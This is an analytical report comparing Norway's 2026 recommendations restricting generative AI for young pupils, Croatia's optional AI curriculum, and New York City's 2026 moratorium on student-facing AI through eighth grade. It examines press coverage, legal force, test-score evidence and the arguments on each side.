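# AI in schools: Norway's primary-school restrictions and Croatia's AI curriculum compared with New York City's 2026 ban

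## How Norway, Croatia and New York came to be compared

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content on request. The best-known examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which can write an essay or answer a school assignment within seconds, as the Danish newspaper B.T. noted in *Minister* (2026). Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, school authorities in many countries have had to decide whether pupils should use such tools and what they should learn about them.

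In the summer of 2026, three authorities decided how to handle AI in schools. Norway's government wants pupils in the first seven grades to generally have no access to generative AI at school, and older pupils to be introduced to it gradually. New York City's school system has imposed a one-year ban on its use by pupils through eighth grade while the city reviews the effects. Croatia offers pupils from the fifth grade onward optional courses in how AI works and how to use it responsibly.

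The contrast between Croatia's curriculum and the Norwegian and American decisions is weaker than it looked in headlines, which called both decisions bans. Norway announced national recommendations, not a legal prohibition. Croatia's courses are voluntary and teach students about AI, which is different from giving every eleven-year-old a chatbot.

### From the first ChatGPT blocks to September 2026

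New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, shortly after Los Angeles did (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed. By May, David Banks, then the chancellor (the head of the city's school system), was ready to "embrace" the chatbot instead.

Croatia's work started on 1 September 2023, when the Croatian Academic and Research Network (CARNET), a public body that supplies schools with digital services, began a six-year project named BrAIn. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Digital Technologies in Education* describes it as the country's first national initiative to bring AI into primary and secondary schooling. Dobrić's *BrAIn* puts the project's value at just under 16 million euros, from the European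 Social Fund Plus, and dates the first trial of the courses to the 2024/25 school year. Teachers in the trial recommended changes, and on 24 April 2026 CARNET announced the revised curriculum in *Extended editions of the curriculum “Artificial Intelligence”*.

The course for the last two years of secondary school was still missing. CARNET had already advertised for people to write it, with applications due by 3 February 2026. In May, Croatia presented BrAIn to the other EU education ministers as its flagship project for AI in schools, in a note that the Council of the European Union circulated as *Navigating the AI Era* (2026). CARNET was recruiting authors more than four months before Norway's government announced any restrictions, so Croatia's curriculum was not a response to them.

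In May 2026 Norway's parliament voted unanimously to ask the government for clear, age-adapted guidelines on AI in schools, according to Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen* ("Clear message from the government"). The prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded at a half-yearly press conference on 19 June, which Elster and Sørbø (2026) covered in *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen* ("Støre wants AI out of primary school"). The government asked the Directorate (Utdanningsdirektoratet, or Udir, the national agency for schools) to issue age-graded national recommendations.

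The international press covered Norway's policy as a prohibition. Solsvik (2026), in the Reuters report *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school*, wrote that it would start with the new school year in late August. Stan (2026), in *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn*, left out "near" the same day, as did The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools*. Universal-Sci's *Norway to restrict primary school pupils’ use of AI* used a milder verb. The Decoder also contrasted Norway with countries moving in the other direction, such as the United Arab Emirates, so the press was already dividing countries into restricters and adopters well before September.

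On 1 September, the Croatian news site tportal reported that CARNET had published the missing course, completing the series from the fifth grade to the end of secondary school (*Od ove školske godine kurikuli o AI-ju dostupni od 5. razreda osnovne*, 2026). On 2 September, 75 days after Støre's press conference, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels announced New York's moratorium. It affects nearly 600,000 pupils, according to *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026).

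### How the press tied New York to Norway

Two articles explicitly linked New York's ban to Norway's. The Next Web's *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* claimed that Norway "did the same nationally". Lahiri, in the Euronews article *Before New York City, Norway had already banned AI in schools*, described New York as the largest American district "to follow Europe's lead". Lahiri also wrote that Støre's worries about children skipping the foundations of reading, writing and mathematics had since been echoed in the United States.

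New York's decision did follow Norway's, but it is unproven that Norway influenced it. The gap was 75 days, which is nearer two and a half months than three. The two politicians gave similar reasons. Støre spoke of pupils missing important steps in learning, and Mamdani of children needing to struggle with hard problems themselves. But neither article quotes a New York official who mentions Norway. The city had its own precedent in its 2023 block, and Los Angeles, which also has no obvious connection to Norway, restricted pupils' access in the same week. Mills Rodrigo places both cities' decisions in that American history.

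*New York forbyr KI i grunnskolen* (2026), a story by the Norwegian news agency NTB that Digi.no published on 3 September, reports New York's decision without mentioning that Norway had taken a similar step in June.

The headline's phrase "the same" is harder to defend. The Next Web itself pointed out that New York is removing software from schools instead of issuing guidance, while Norway's government had asked for recommendations, which are guidance. By the article's own distinction, the two authorities took different approaches, and the headline equates them only because both aim to keep young pupils from using chatbots at school.

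Both articles also used the pairing to make a point about European law. The EU's AI Act treats certain educational uses of AI as high-risk, including admission decisions, the evaluation of learning and the monitoring of exams. These are all uses by an institution on a pupil, so a chatbot that a pupil opens to write an essay is not covered. The EU has also postponed the obligations to December 2027. The articles therefore concluded that limits on children's use come from national governments, and cited Italy's rule on parental consent as another example.

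Neither article mentions Croatia, which is slightly odd because the argument concerns the EU and Croatia is the only one of the three places in it. The three-way comparison therefore did not come from that press coverage. It is worth making because Croatia completed its courses the day before New York announced its moratorium, and because the courses begin at an age when Norway and New York both want pupils kept away from generative AI. Comparing only the two restrictions would also leave out the question of what children ought to know about the technology.

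### Who runs the schools, and which ages the grades cover

Decisions by a government, a digital agency and a city school district will not have the same force, even where the wording is similar.

In Norway the national government sets policy and curricula, but municipalities own the schools for grades 1 to 10 and counties own the upper secondary schools. Official documents call them school owners, and they have been responsible for choosing AI tools. Udir's earlier guidance, *Alderstilpasset bruk av KI* ("Age-appropriate use of AI"), directs them to procurement tips and to the experience of Asker, a municipality that had adapted chatbots for its own pupils. The June announcement did not change this structure, and the government made recommendations on AI rather than proposing a law. At the same press conference, Støre did propose a law to guarantee pupils access to printed teaching materials.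 Elster and Sørbø quote him calling that proposal a clear signal to the municipalities.

Croatia also has a national school system, but schools decide whether to teach CARNET's courses. CARNET writes the curricula and supports the teachers, but it is not the ministry and does not own any of the schools. Primary schools offer the course as an extracurricular activity, and secondary schools offer it as an optional subject.

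New York City is a single school district, one of thousands in the United States. It approves the software on its own devices and can switch that software off, so its decision takes effect more directly than Norway's. But the decision applies only to the city's public schools. Los Angeles wrote different rules in the same week, and Lahiri counts at least 37 states with official AI guidance.

| | Norway | Croatia | New York City |
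|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | National government, through the Directorate | CARNET, a national public body | The city's school district |
| Who carries it out | Municipalities and counties as school owners | Schools and teachers that opt in | The district's own schools |
| Key date | 19 June 2026, for the school year from late August | 1 September 2026, when the series was complete | 2 September 2026, for the 2026–27 school year |
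| Grades at the centre of the policy | 1–7 (about 6 to 13) | Primary 5–8 (about 11 to 15) and secondary 1–4 (about 15 to 19) | 2-K to 8 (about 2 to 14) |
| Older pupils | Grades 8–10, then upper secondary (up to about 19) | Included above | High school (14 and older) |

Solsvik gives the ages as 6 to 13 for Norway's first seven grades, 14 to 16 for lower secondary school and 17 to 19 for upper secondary. These figures are rounded, since Norwegian children normally start first grade in the calendar year they turn 6 and so reach eighth grade in the year they turn 13. New York uses the same calendar-year rule, so its grade numbers match Norway's well. Croatian children start at 6 or 7 and are on average a little older in each grade.

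Grade numbers are a better guide than the phrase "primary school". The Norwegian *barneskole*, to which the strictest recommendation applies, ends after seventh grade, while Croatian primary school lasts eight years. New York's moratorium covers elementary and middle schools, including 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds. Confusion is most likely over eighth grade, which New York's moratorium covers but which in Norway is part of lower secondary school, where a gentler recommendation applies.

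### Using AI and studying it

American officials use "student-facing" AI to mean AI that pupils use themselves. The term excludes tools for staff, and New York's teachers may still plan lessons with AI. It also excludes the systems on the EU's high-risk list, such as software that an institution uses to mark pupils' work. New York separately bars pupils of every age from using companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship or emotional support.

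"AI literacy" is harder to define. Here it means understanding how AI works, where it fails and how to use it responsibly, but Lahiri reports that American states do not agree on what it means or how to teach it. Journalists' comparisons can therefore mix different meanings of the term. Lahiri and The Next Web both present New York's AI lessons for high-school pupils as something Europe mandated first, because Article 4 of the AI Act has required "sufficient AI literacy" since February 2025. But Article 4 applies to organisations that deploy AI systems. It is more about training staff than teaching teenagers, and it is not why Croatian or Italian pupils get AI lessons.

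The comparison depends on the difference between using AI to do schoolwork and studying AI itself. A pupil who asks a chatbot to summarise a novel is using AI. Pupils can study AI without touching a chatbot, for example by looking at a printed chatbot answer, finding that it cites a book that does not exist, and learning why such errors happen. *AI v škole* ("AI in school", 2025), a Slovak curriculum document, argues that showing pupils a range of tools does not teach them about AI, just as a trip to the zoo does not replace lessons in zoology.

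The image shows that using AI is not enough to understand it. It leaves open whether pupils can understand AI without using it, since a zoology course without animals would also be inadequate. Norway's education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, thinks that at least younger pupils can. She said in June that pupils must still learn about AI but need not use it themselves until lower secondary school, once they have the most important skills. Denmark made a similar distinction in national guidelines on 25 November 2026. Danish pupils should learn about AI from grades 4 to 6 and use it in schoolwork from grade 7 at the earliest, and only where it helps them learn the subject. B.T. reported that these, like Norway's recommendations, are guidelines and not a general ban.

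The leader of Utdanningsforbundet, a Norwegian teachers' union, welcomed clearer national guidelines but told NTB that removing access to AI for every primary pupil seemed very intrusive. He said there was still a discussion to have about when children should begin to learn about AI, so he apparently sees a decision about access as partly a decision about teaching.

Croatia has separate documents for teaching pupils about AI and for using AI in teaching. The AI courses aim to help pupils, guided by a teacher, understand how AI works, according to Bug.hr's *Kurikuli o umjetnoj inteligenciji dostupni od 5. razreda osnovne*. Guidelines that CARNET published in February 2026 give advice on using AI in ordinary teaching, and a school can follow them without offering the courses. *Croatia* (2026), from the EU's vocational training agency Cedefop, summarises the guidelines.

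The Norwegian and New York decisions mostly govern pupils' use of AI, while the Croatian courses let pupils study it, so a government could adopt both. Under the June recommendations, a Norwegian school could teach ten-year-olds how a chatbot produces its answers, provided that the lessons did not require the children to use one.

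## Norway: basic skills before generative AI

On the day of Støre's press conference, Norway's Ministry of Education and Research sent the Directorate a written order on generative AI. The order is number 12 in Kunnskapsdepartementet's *Tillegg nr. 1 til tildelingsbrev til Utdanningsdirektoratet for 2026-06* (2026), a collection of supplements to the Directorate's instructions for the year. It is much more detailed than the news reports and differs from them in a few places.

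### Three steps and their exceptions

In grades 1 to 7, schools should "in the main" not give pupils access to generative AI. In grades 8 to 10, pupils can use it gradually and cautiously, but their teachers must have sufficient competence before the pupils get training or access. In upper secondary school, pupils should learn to use it appropriately for academic work and to prepare for further study and employment.

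The ministry's definition of generative AI covers stand-alone chatbots and any pupil-facing function that runs on the same technology inside a textbook, learning resource or school platform. A municipality that blocks ChatGPT but keeps a reading app with a built-in AI tutor has therefore not followed the recommendation. The definition also appears to cover chatbots that municipalities such as Asker have adapted for their own pupils. In 2024, Udir described two ways of suiting AI to a child's age, regulating access and adapting the technology itself, and left school owners to judge whether to offer pupils AI at all. The government now wants one national policy for the first seven grades, and adapting the technology no longer seems to be enough.

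None of the three steps concerns teachers' own use of generative AI. The ministry noted that many teachers already use it to plan lessons, adapt materials and do administrative work, and that it is among the subjects in which most of them want more training.

Pupils of any age can still get access if there are strong reasons for it. The ministry's two examples were individually adapted teaching and special language teaching, which is extra support for pupils who do not yet know enough Norwegian to follow ordinary lessons. Nordtun, the education minister, told NTB that good AI, used well, can promote learning in some situations, and she gave the same two examples, Digi.no reported. So the government accepts that generative AI can help some young children, but holds that the ordinary pupil should do without it.

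How much this concession matters depends on how broadly the Directorate defines it. A newly arrived eight-year-old who uses an AI translator to follow a science lesson is an easy case. A whole class practising English conversation with a chatbot is a harder one, because it is also language teaching, but not the special kind named in the order. The ministry asked the Directorate to describe the exceptions by 1 October, seven weeks after the deadline for the age recommendations, so the school year could start before schools knew who was exempt.

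The second step has a longer gap, because the Directorate has until 31 May 2027 to describe what teachers need to know before they use generative AI with pupils in different grades and subjects. By then the first school year under the recommendations will be nearly over. Until it does, each lower secondary school has to decide for itself whether its teachers are competent enough, although the national recommendations were meant to reduce this kind of local judgement.

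English-language reports mostly missed this condition. Solsvik wrote that lower secondary pupils could adopt the tools under teachers' supervision, and Stan wrote "direct supervision". That is a different requirement, because a teacher can supervise a class using a chatbot without knowing anything about chatbots. Stan also wrote that the government encourages older pupils to use AI appropriately on their own, but the ministry wrote that they should learn to use it, which implies that someone teaches them.

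In the order, the ministry also told the Directorate to assume that pupils will gradually become able to reflect on AI in learning and in society, including before they are advised to use it for schoolwork. The ministry wants children to understand how companies shape digital content for each user and how algorithms can affect democratic processes. It did not say in which grade teaching about AI should begin or how many lessons it should take.

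### What schools have to follow

The order binds the Directorate, which has to carry out its ministry's instructions, but not municipalities or schools. The ministry ordered a recommendation (*anbefaling*), so a municipality that kept giving sixth-graders a chatbot would not break the law merely by ignoring it. The municipality would still have to comply with privacy law and the national curriculum, and would probably have to explain the decision to parents.

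The ministry's language sounds stricter than a recommendation in places. It wrote that the purpose was first of all to "take control" of the use of generative AI, and that it wanted a framework that contributes to restrictions in grades 1 to 10. This may be one reason the foreign press interpreted the policy as a ban. But the government was using binding rules for other school matters in the same months, so its choice of a recommendation for AI looks deliberate.

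The closest comparison is with Norway's rules on digital devices in general. In *Læreplanendring om varsom bruk av digitale enheter på 1.-4. trinn* ("Curriculum change on careful use of digital devices in grades 1–4"), Utdanningsdirektoratet told municipalities that, from 1 August 2026, every subject curriculum would require especially careful use of devices in the first four grades, and that devices must not dominate the teaching. Norwegian curricula have the force of regulations, so schools must comply. The ministry also plans a regulation to reorganise the school day in grades 1 and 2.

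| Measure | Form | Must schools comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, all grades | Recommendations from the Directorate | No |
| Digital devices, grades 1–4 | Curriculum change from 1 August 2026 | Yes |
| New school day, grades 1–2 | Planned regulation, for all schools from 2028/29 | Yes, from then |
| Printed teaching materials, grades 1–10 | Proposed law | Only if parliament passes it |
| AI glasses | Request from the minister | Only where local rules ban them |

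The rule on devices is binding but vague, since teachers could easily disagree about when a tablet "dominates" a lesson. The AI recommendation is much more specific, but schools don't have to follow it.

On 22 August, at the start of the school year, Nordtun asked municipalities and schools to ban AI glasses, which can film and record other people, in their local rules of conduct (last row of the table). Digi.no's *Kunnskapsministeren ber skoler forby KI-briller* (2026) ("Education minister asks schools to ban AI glasses") described the request as consistent with the government's existing line and repeated the June wording of the steps for primary and lower secondary school.

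The ministry had told the Directorate to show it the age recommendations and then publish them on the Directorate's website by 12 August. The deadline alone does not show that the Directorate published them, and the NTB story of 22 August attributes the policy to the government without mentioning a text from the Directorate. The ministry's wording is therefore the safest guide to what Norway recommends. The Directorate could add to that wording but could change little, because the ministry had already fixed the content of all three steps.

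Changes are more likely in 2027. By 31 March the Directorate must advise the ministry on whether to revise the recommendations, and report on how comparable countries handle generative AI in schools, including any regulation. The report will presumably cover Denmark, whose November guidelines allow use from seventh grade at the earliest, according to the newspaper Jyllands-Posten. The minimum age is the same as in Norway, although the grade is one lower, because Danish children start first grade a year later. The ministry also reserved the right to adjust the order after a public committee on the future of Norway's common school makes its recommendations.

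### Why the government wants young pupils to wait

Støre's main argument is that uncritical use of generative AI makes children more likely to skip important steps in learning. To write a short text about a book, for example, a ten-year-old has to remember what happened, decide what matters, put it in order, spell it and read it through. The exercise is meant to make the child practise these steps, and a chatbot can produce the text without them. Kunnskapsdepartementet added that companies have built the large chatbots to deliver content without friction, which is useful in office work but doesn't suit a school exercise that is meant to take effort.

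This would apply to pupils of any age, so the government needs a further reason to treat the youngest differently. In a press release that Elster and Sørbø quoted, Nordtun said the youngest pupils lack the knowledge, critical reflection and self-regulation to use AI well. A pupil who knows little about a subject cannot tell when a chatbot's answer is wrong, and one who is not used to questioning fluent text will not check it. A child also needs self-regulation, the ability to stay on task, to ask for a hint without going on to ask for the full answer. Older pupils have these abilities to varying degrees, which fits gradual access better than a single age limit.

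The ministry also relied on preliminary assessments by the government's Malthe-Sørenssen committee. According to the ministry's summary, the committee thinks that basic skills and the capacity for critical and creative thinking will remain at least as important as before. It warns of "(meta)cognitive laziness", in which learners stop monitoring their own thinking because a tool does it for them. It also says that long-term use of generative AI to offload mental work harms memory, attention, problem-solving and critical thinking. As summarised, these claims are about learners in general, not seven-year-olds in particular, and they support the worry about skipped steps more than a boundary between seventh and eighth grade. This report later considers whether experiments with pupils support them.

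Some of the reasons are social. Nordtun wants pupils to form good relationships with teachers and classmates before they use AI, and the committee thinks the tools can get in the way of discussion and cooperation. The ministry's list of risks includes privacy problems, distrust between teachers and pupils, difficulty assessing pupils' work, and a loss of linguistic diversity. The last is a concern because Norway has two written standards of Norwegian and several Sámi languages.

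Solsvik reports that Norwegian schools began to adopt computers in the 1990s and tablets after the iPad appeared in 2010, and came to rely less on books and handwriting. Støre now thinks earlier governments gave digital media too much weight, according to The Decoder. Nordtun told NTB that Norway must not repeat the mistake of introducing digital devices uncritically among the youngest pupils.

The ministry concluded that schools should apply a precautionary principle to the youngest pupils, which it had already written into its budget proposal for 2026. Schools hold back without waiting for proof of harm, and those who want young children to use the technology have to show that it helps. This is the best part of the government's case, because it does not depend on settled evidence. ideas2evidence's *KI i skolen* ("AI in schools"), a study that the Directorate commissioned and that draws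 on interviews with head teachers, notes that knowledge of how Norwegian schools work with AI in practice is still limited. Even if generative AI turns out to be useful for ten-year-olds, waiting means they lose a few years of access to a tool they will meet anyway, whereas if the worry is right, early use may take away part of the period in which they are supposed to learn to read and write.

Waiting also has drawbacks. The exceptions cover pupils with strong reasons for using AI, but not a child who would have learned somewhat faster with a good tutoring program. The analogy with tablets is also imperfect, because schools chose to buy the tablets and hand them out, but they do not control whether a pupil opens a chatbot at home.

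The same regret explains the return to books. Kunnskapsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev til Udir for 2026*, the main letter of instructions to the Directorate, lists the government's aims for the year. They include more concentration and less screen use in school, and Norwegian pupils who are once again among the best readers in the world. Støre's proposed law on printed teaching materials and the curriculum change on devices are part of this programme. The money has been modest so far. In April the ministry added 12 million kroner, or about 20 kroner for each pupil in grades 1 to 10, to its grants for physical textbooks and for digital materials for pupils with dyslexia and other reading difficulties.

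### The test scores fell before ChatGPT

When Støre announced the recommendations, he said that uncritical use of AI can make pupils skip steps and that Norwegian pupils' results are falling. He then said that the government was acting to turn this around. The government pointed to two international tests, PISA and PIRLS. PISA, which the OECD runs, tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. PIRLS tests younger children's reading, and in Norway fifth-graders take it. According to Digi.no, one in four Norwegian pupils reads below the minimum that the OECD considers necessary for further schooling and work.

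Norway's average scores have clearly dropped. The two tests use separate scales, so a PISA score cannot be compared with a PIRLS score.

| Test | 2015 (PIRLS: 2016) | 2018 | 2022 (PIRLS: 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISA reading | 513 | 499 | 477 |
| PISA mathematics | 502 | 501 | 468 |
| PISA science | 498 | 490 | 478 |
| PIRLS reading, fifth grade | 559 | – | 539 |

The ministry wrote that Norwegian results have fallen more than those of other countries. This is true of the latest PISA interval when Norway is compared with the OECD average. Between 2018 and 2022, Norway's scores fell by 22 points in reading and 33 in mathematics, while the OECD average fell by about 10 and 15.

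But generative AI cannot have caused the decline in the table, because Norwegian pupils sat PIRLS in 2021 and PISA in the spring of 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Pupils also had no chatbots for most of the period in which Nordtun sees a decline. When she received a new report on the state of Norwegian schools on 11 August, she spoke of a downward trend over the past decade, as NTB reported in Kommunal Rapport's *Kunnskapsministeren om situasjonen i skolen* (2026) ("The education minister on the situation in schools").

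The ministry's written order is more careful than Støre's remarks. The ministry feared that uncritical use of generative AI would reinforce a decline already under way, but it did not blame AI for the decline. That fear is reasonable, because pupils who read poorly have more to lose from a tool that reads for them and are less able to notice its mistakes. But keeping AI out of primary school can at most prevent a further fall in scores, not bring them back up, because AI was absent when they fell.

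Tablets fit the dates better. The 15-year-olds who took PISA in 2022 had started school in 2012, just as the iPad was reaching classrooms. The ministry wrote that the international studies go far towards establishing that more screen use and weaker results occur together, but this leaves the cause open. Pupils who spend more time on screens may differ from the others in ways that also affect their reading, and the pandemic closed schools between the last two PISA rounds. Norway's reading score was also low in 2006, at 484, four years before the first iPad, so some of the later fall is from the unusually good result of 2015. The ministry has also named problems other than screens. When it ordered the new school day for grades 1 and 2 in March, it mentioned falling motivation, less well-being, and more bullying and absence, and cited an evaluation which found that play had declined in the early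 grades.

PISA 2025 is the first round whose pupils had lived with chatbots for a couple of years. The OECD had scheduled the results for September 2026, too late to inform a decision made in June. A further fall in scores would be consistent with the government's fear but would not confirm it, because an average score cannot separate the effect of chatbots from that of phones, tablets or lost school time.

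### Too intrusive, or too passive

Critics objected to the plan from opposite directions. The teachers' union Utdanningsforbundet found it very intrusive, although it looked forward to helping write the guidelines. The government can partly reply that schools may still give AI to pupils who have strong reasons to use it, and that the recommendations leave the final decision to municipalities. Neither reply fully answers the union's objection to a general rule for all children in seven grades, since six-year-olds and twelve-year-olds are very different users. The ministry divided the thirteen years of schooling into three blocks that match the existing types of school, which is convenient for administrators, but neither Nordtun's reasons nor the committee's show that children become ready for AI when they change schools.

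The union also asked when pupils should begin to learn about AI. The order gives a partial answer, that pupils should reflect on AI before they use it, but it doesn't specify a grade or a number of lessons.

Other teachers thought the government had waited too long. Helle Christin Nyhuus, who leads the teachers' organisation Lektorlaget, complained in January that national authorities had let the development go much too far without acting. By autumn 2025, most primary school heads were already reporting that their pupils used AI.

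Ola Svenneby, the deputy leader of the Conservative Party, called the June announcement surprisingly passive. His party had proposed parliament's May resolution, and he complained that the government was presenting three measures parliament had already passed, at a time when the Office of the Auditor General was severely criticising its school policy. The complaint is fair about the timing, since parliament had already told the government to produce guidelines, but less fair about the content, since the resolution was a single sentence with no age limits. The government decided that the limit should fall after seventh grade, that lower secondary teachers must be competent first, and that some pupils should be exempt. Parliament had asked for guidelines rather than a prohibition, so the government's measures had about the legal force the Conservatives had proposed.

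Svenneby's deeper complaint was that none of this deals with the fundamental problems in Norwegian schools. The fall in scores before chatbots existed supports him. The government would answer that its programme also includes books, clearer curricula, more arithmetic across subjects and a different start to school. Those measures make the AI recommendations a smaller part of the solution than the headlines of 19 June implied.

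A third objection is about what school is for. *Skolen skal ikke beskytte barna mot framtiden, men ruste dem for den* (Kommunal Rapport, 9 September 2026) argued that schools should equip children for the future, not protect them from it. It also expressed concern about how an increasingly polarised debate on technology was affecting teachers and school leaders. The ministry could accept most of this argument. It wrote that its goal was the best possible use of AI, "not the most possible", and it wants every upper secondary pupil to learn to use the technology. The two sides disagree about what equips a ten-year-old for the future. The government puts reading, writing and arithmetic first, on the theory that pupils who have mastered them can quickly learn to use a chatbot later, while those who start with the chatbot may never fully catch up.

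## New York: a one-year pause while the effects are studied

Mamdani and Samuels share Støre's worry that AI lets children skip the hard part of learning, but they responded with a temporary rule for the city's own schools. During the 2026–27 school year, schools may not use software with student-facing generative AI in any grade from 2-K to eighth. Those grades hold two-thirds of the system's pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The office called the moratorium the broadest in the nation. Axios reported in *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) that Los Angeles announced a districtwide moratorium on school devices later the same day, and that moratorium may be broader.

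### From a yellow light to a moratorium

The school system had been more permissive six months earlier, in March 2026. Samuels issued guidance then that sorted uses of AI by traffic-light colour, with red for deciding grades, green for planning lessons and yellow for pupils' own use. Yellow meant that teachers had to judge, with caution, when and how to allow it. Critics found the guidance too vague, and thousands of parents petitioned for a moratorium, as Gould reported in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (2026).

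In June, 29 of the City Council's 51 members wrote to the mayor to complain that the school system had not engaged parents and teachers enough or dealt with concerns about pupils' data, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026). Samuels told principals to stop buying software until new rules were ready. He later acknowledged that the March guidance had "missed the mark", according to Gioino's *Mamdani to New York City kids* (2026).

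When a reporter asked Mamdani how the city had got from the March guidance to a moratorium, he said the earlier announcement was meant to begin a conversation (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). Noel Hidalgo of BetaNYC, a civic-technology group, wrote in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (2026) that parents forced the change, and the order of events fits that account. The March guidelines already barred teachers from using AI to decide grades, a rule the city has kept, so Hidalgo goes too far in adding that they restricted nothing.

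### What schools may still do before high school

*A Note from Chancellor Samuels* specifies that the moratorium covers only generative AI. It seems to exclude programs that only find patterns in a pupil's answers and pick the next exercise. The city is also switching off AI functions in dozens of programs it had approved. The ban on companion chatbots goes further than the rest of the policy, because it applies through the end of high school and, as Hidalgo reads it, has no exemptions.

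Disabled pupils keep the assistive technology in their individualized education plans (IEPs) or 504 plans, which set out the support a school must give a particular child. The law requires the city to provide that technology. Pupils learning English also keep the tools they need to follow lessons and communicate.

When asked for examples, Mamdani's education adviser, Ailish Brady, named an app that translates between teachers and pupils or their parents, and eye-tracking software that lets pupils with severe cerebral palsy type. The eye-tracking software need not use generative AI, and Brady mentioned it to explain who is exempt from the new screen-time limits, so it is still unclear which generative tools a disabled ten-year-old may use. A teacher who thinks a tool outside the child's plan would help can discuss it with the school's IEP coordinator. Norway's ministry made an exception for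 much the same children, but on the looser test of "strong reasons".

The screen limits are a separate part of the policy. Pupils up to second grade should have no individual screen time in class. The city recommends a daily maximum of 30 minutes for third- to fifth-graders and 45 minutes for middle-school pupils, with exceptions for tests, e-books, coding and robotics.

Teachers in all grades may use AI to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages. They may not use it to grade work, monitor behaviour or write special education plans, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). Schools may not use it to decide whether a pupil moves up a grade or graduates, and only qualified staff may counsel pupils or handle a crisis. New York is stricter here than Norway, whose three steps do not cover teachers' own use. Samuels said these staff rules had not changed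 since March.

### High school: five pilots and ninety minutes of lessons

Most high-school classrooms will also have no generative AI. The exceptions are career programmes, in which pupils may use the tools of a trade under a teacher's supervision, and five pilot programmes. At most 50,000 pupils can take part in the pilots, in no more than five classes per school, and each pupil can join only one. Chalkbeat puts the 50,000 limit at about 17% of the city's high-school pupils.

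| Pilot | What pupils do | Planned time |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Analyse texts closely and support claims with evidence | Up to 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Work through maths problems with step-by-step coaching and explain their reasoning | Up to 20 minutes a week |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise with texts or videos that the teacher has chosen | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
| Playlab | Use apps made for an assignment and check AI output for bias and faulty reasoning | Up to two assignments per marking period |
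| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Develop an AI solution to a problem in their community | One class period a week |

The Quill, Edia and Brisk Teaching pilots use AI to teach other subjects, while pupils in the Intel programme, and partly those using Playlab, study AI itself. A good result in maths coaching would therefore not show that pupils had come to understand AI.

Mamdani said none of the five programs are chatbots, but *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reported that some include chatbots that help with reading, maths and grammar. Mamdani may have meant general-purpose chatbots, since he also said the city was not bringing ChatGPT or Claude into its curricula. The distinction matters less to a parent, because the pupil is still typing to a program that replies. On 9 September, the day before most pupils returned, officials had not yet chosen the schools.

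Every high-school pupil must also complete two 45-minute lessons a year in AI literacy. The lessons cover how AI works, privacy, bias, misinformation and the risk of relying too much on AI. Pupils in pilots and career programmes take a longer course, but the policy guarantees most others only the two lessons a year.

Hidalgo noticed that the city announced no such lessons below ninth grade. Council Member Gale Brewer, who supports the mayor, seems to have understood otherwise. In the mayor's press release, she welcomed "age-appropriate AI literacy in K–8", which the rules do not mention. Norway's ministry did ask that younger pupils reflect on AI before they use it, although it gave no timetable. New York's policy does not forbid sixth-grade teachers from explaining how chatbots work, but it gives schools no reason to make time for it.

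### The burden of proof

Mamdani disagrees with what he says technology companies want people to believe, that AI in early education is inevitable and necessary. "I have yet to see a study showing that AI is beneficial" for elementary and middle-school pupils, he said, apart from research sponsored by companies with something to sell. He thinks schools should adopt a product only when there is good evidence that it helps children learn, not because it is used everywhere else.

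Samuels argued that children learn by getting things wrong and trying again, whether they are first-graders sounding out a word or eighth-graders solving for *x*, and that they lose this practice if software does the work for them. Both he and Mamdani also stressed what children get from teachers and classmates. These arguments are close to the Norwegian government's, but Mamdani also expressed a distrust of the companies selling the software that is much less prominent in Norway. He spoke of profit repeatedly and promised that companies would not mine children's data.

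His statement about studies describes what he has seen and is not a finding that AI harms young children. Axios called the research on AI's educational value mixed, with some studies finding gains from personalised tutors and others linking AI-assisted essays to weaker critical thinking. Waiting is still reasonable when independent evidence is lacking, particularly for a school system that buys for 600,000 children who cannot choose for themselves.

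Mamdani compared AI to a kitchen, where a six-year-old is too young to slice an onion or use a stove but a sixteen-year-old is mature enough to learn. The comparison makes an age limit sound sensible but doesn't show where it should fall, and the moratorium also covers thirteen-year-olds, many of whom can already use a stove. Parents usually teach cooking in stages and supervise their children, which is closer to Norway's plan for grades 8 to 10 than to a complete ban until high school.

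The city has also not held the high-school pilots to Mamdani's standard of proof. Its regular software review checks privacy and security. Samuels wrote that the school system wants to add checks on bias and on whether a tool teaches, and that it is still developing a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots. Mamdani said it would be irresponsible not to prepare teenagers for a world full of AI, so he is willing to let them start before the evidence is in.

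### What the city can learn in a year

A new body, the Technology in Schools Coalition, will assess the moratorium and the pilots. Its members are to include pupils, teachers, parents, elected officials, advocates, union representatives and experts. Its report, due in April 2027, must recommend a policy for later years. Mamdani has promised to extend or amend the moratorium if the results justify it.

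No findings or amendments appear to have come out by early December 2026, and none were due from the coalition by then. Samuels's policy page describes the coalition as still forming. The April deadline falls before the end of the school year, when Mamdani said the city would meet with teachers, parents and pupils to decide what had worked.

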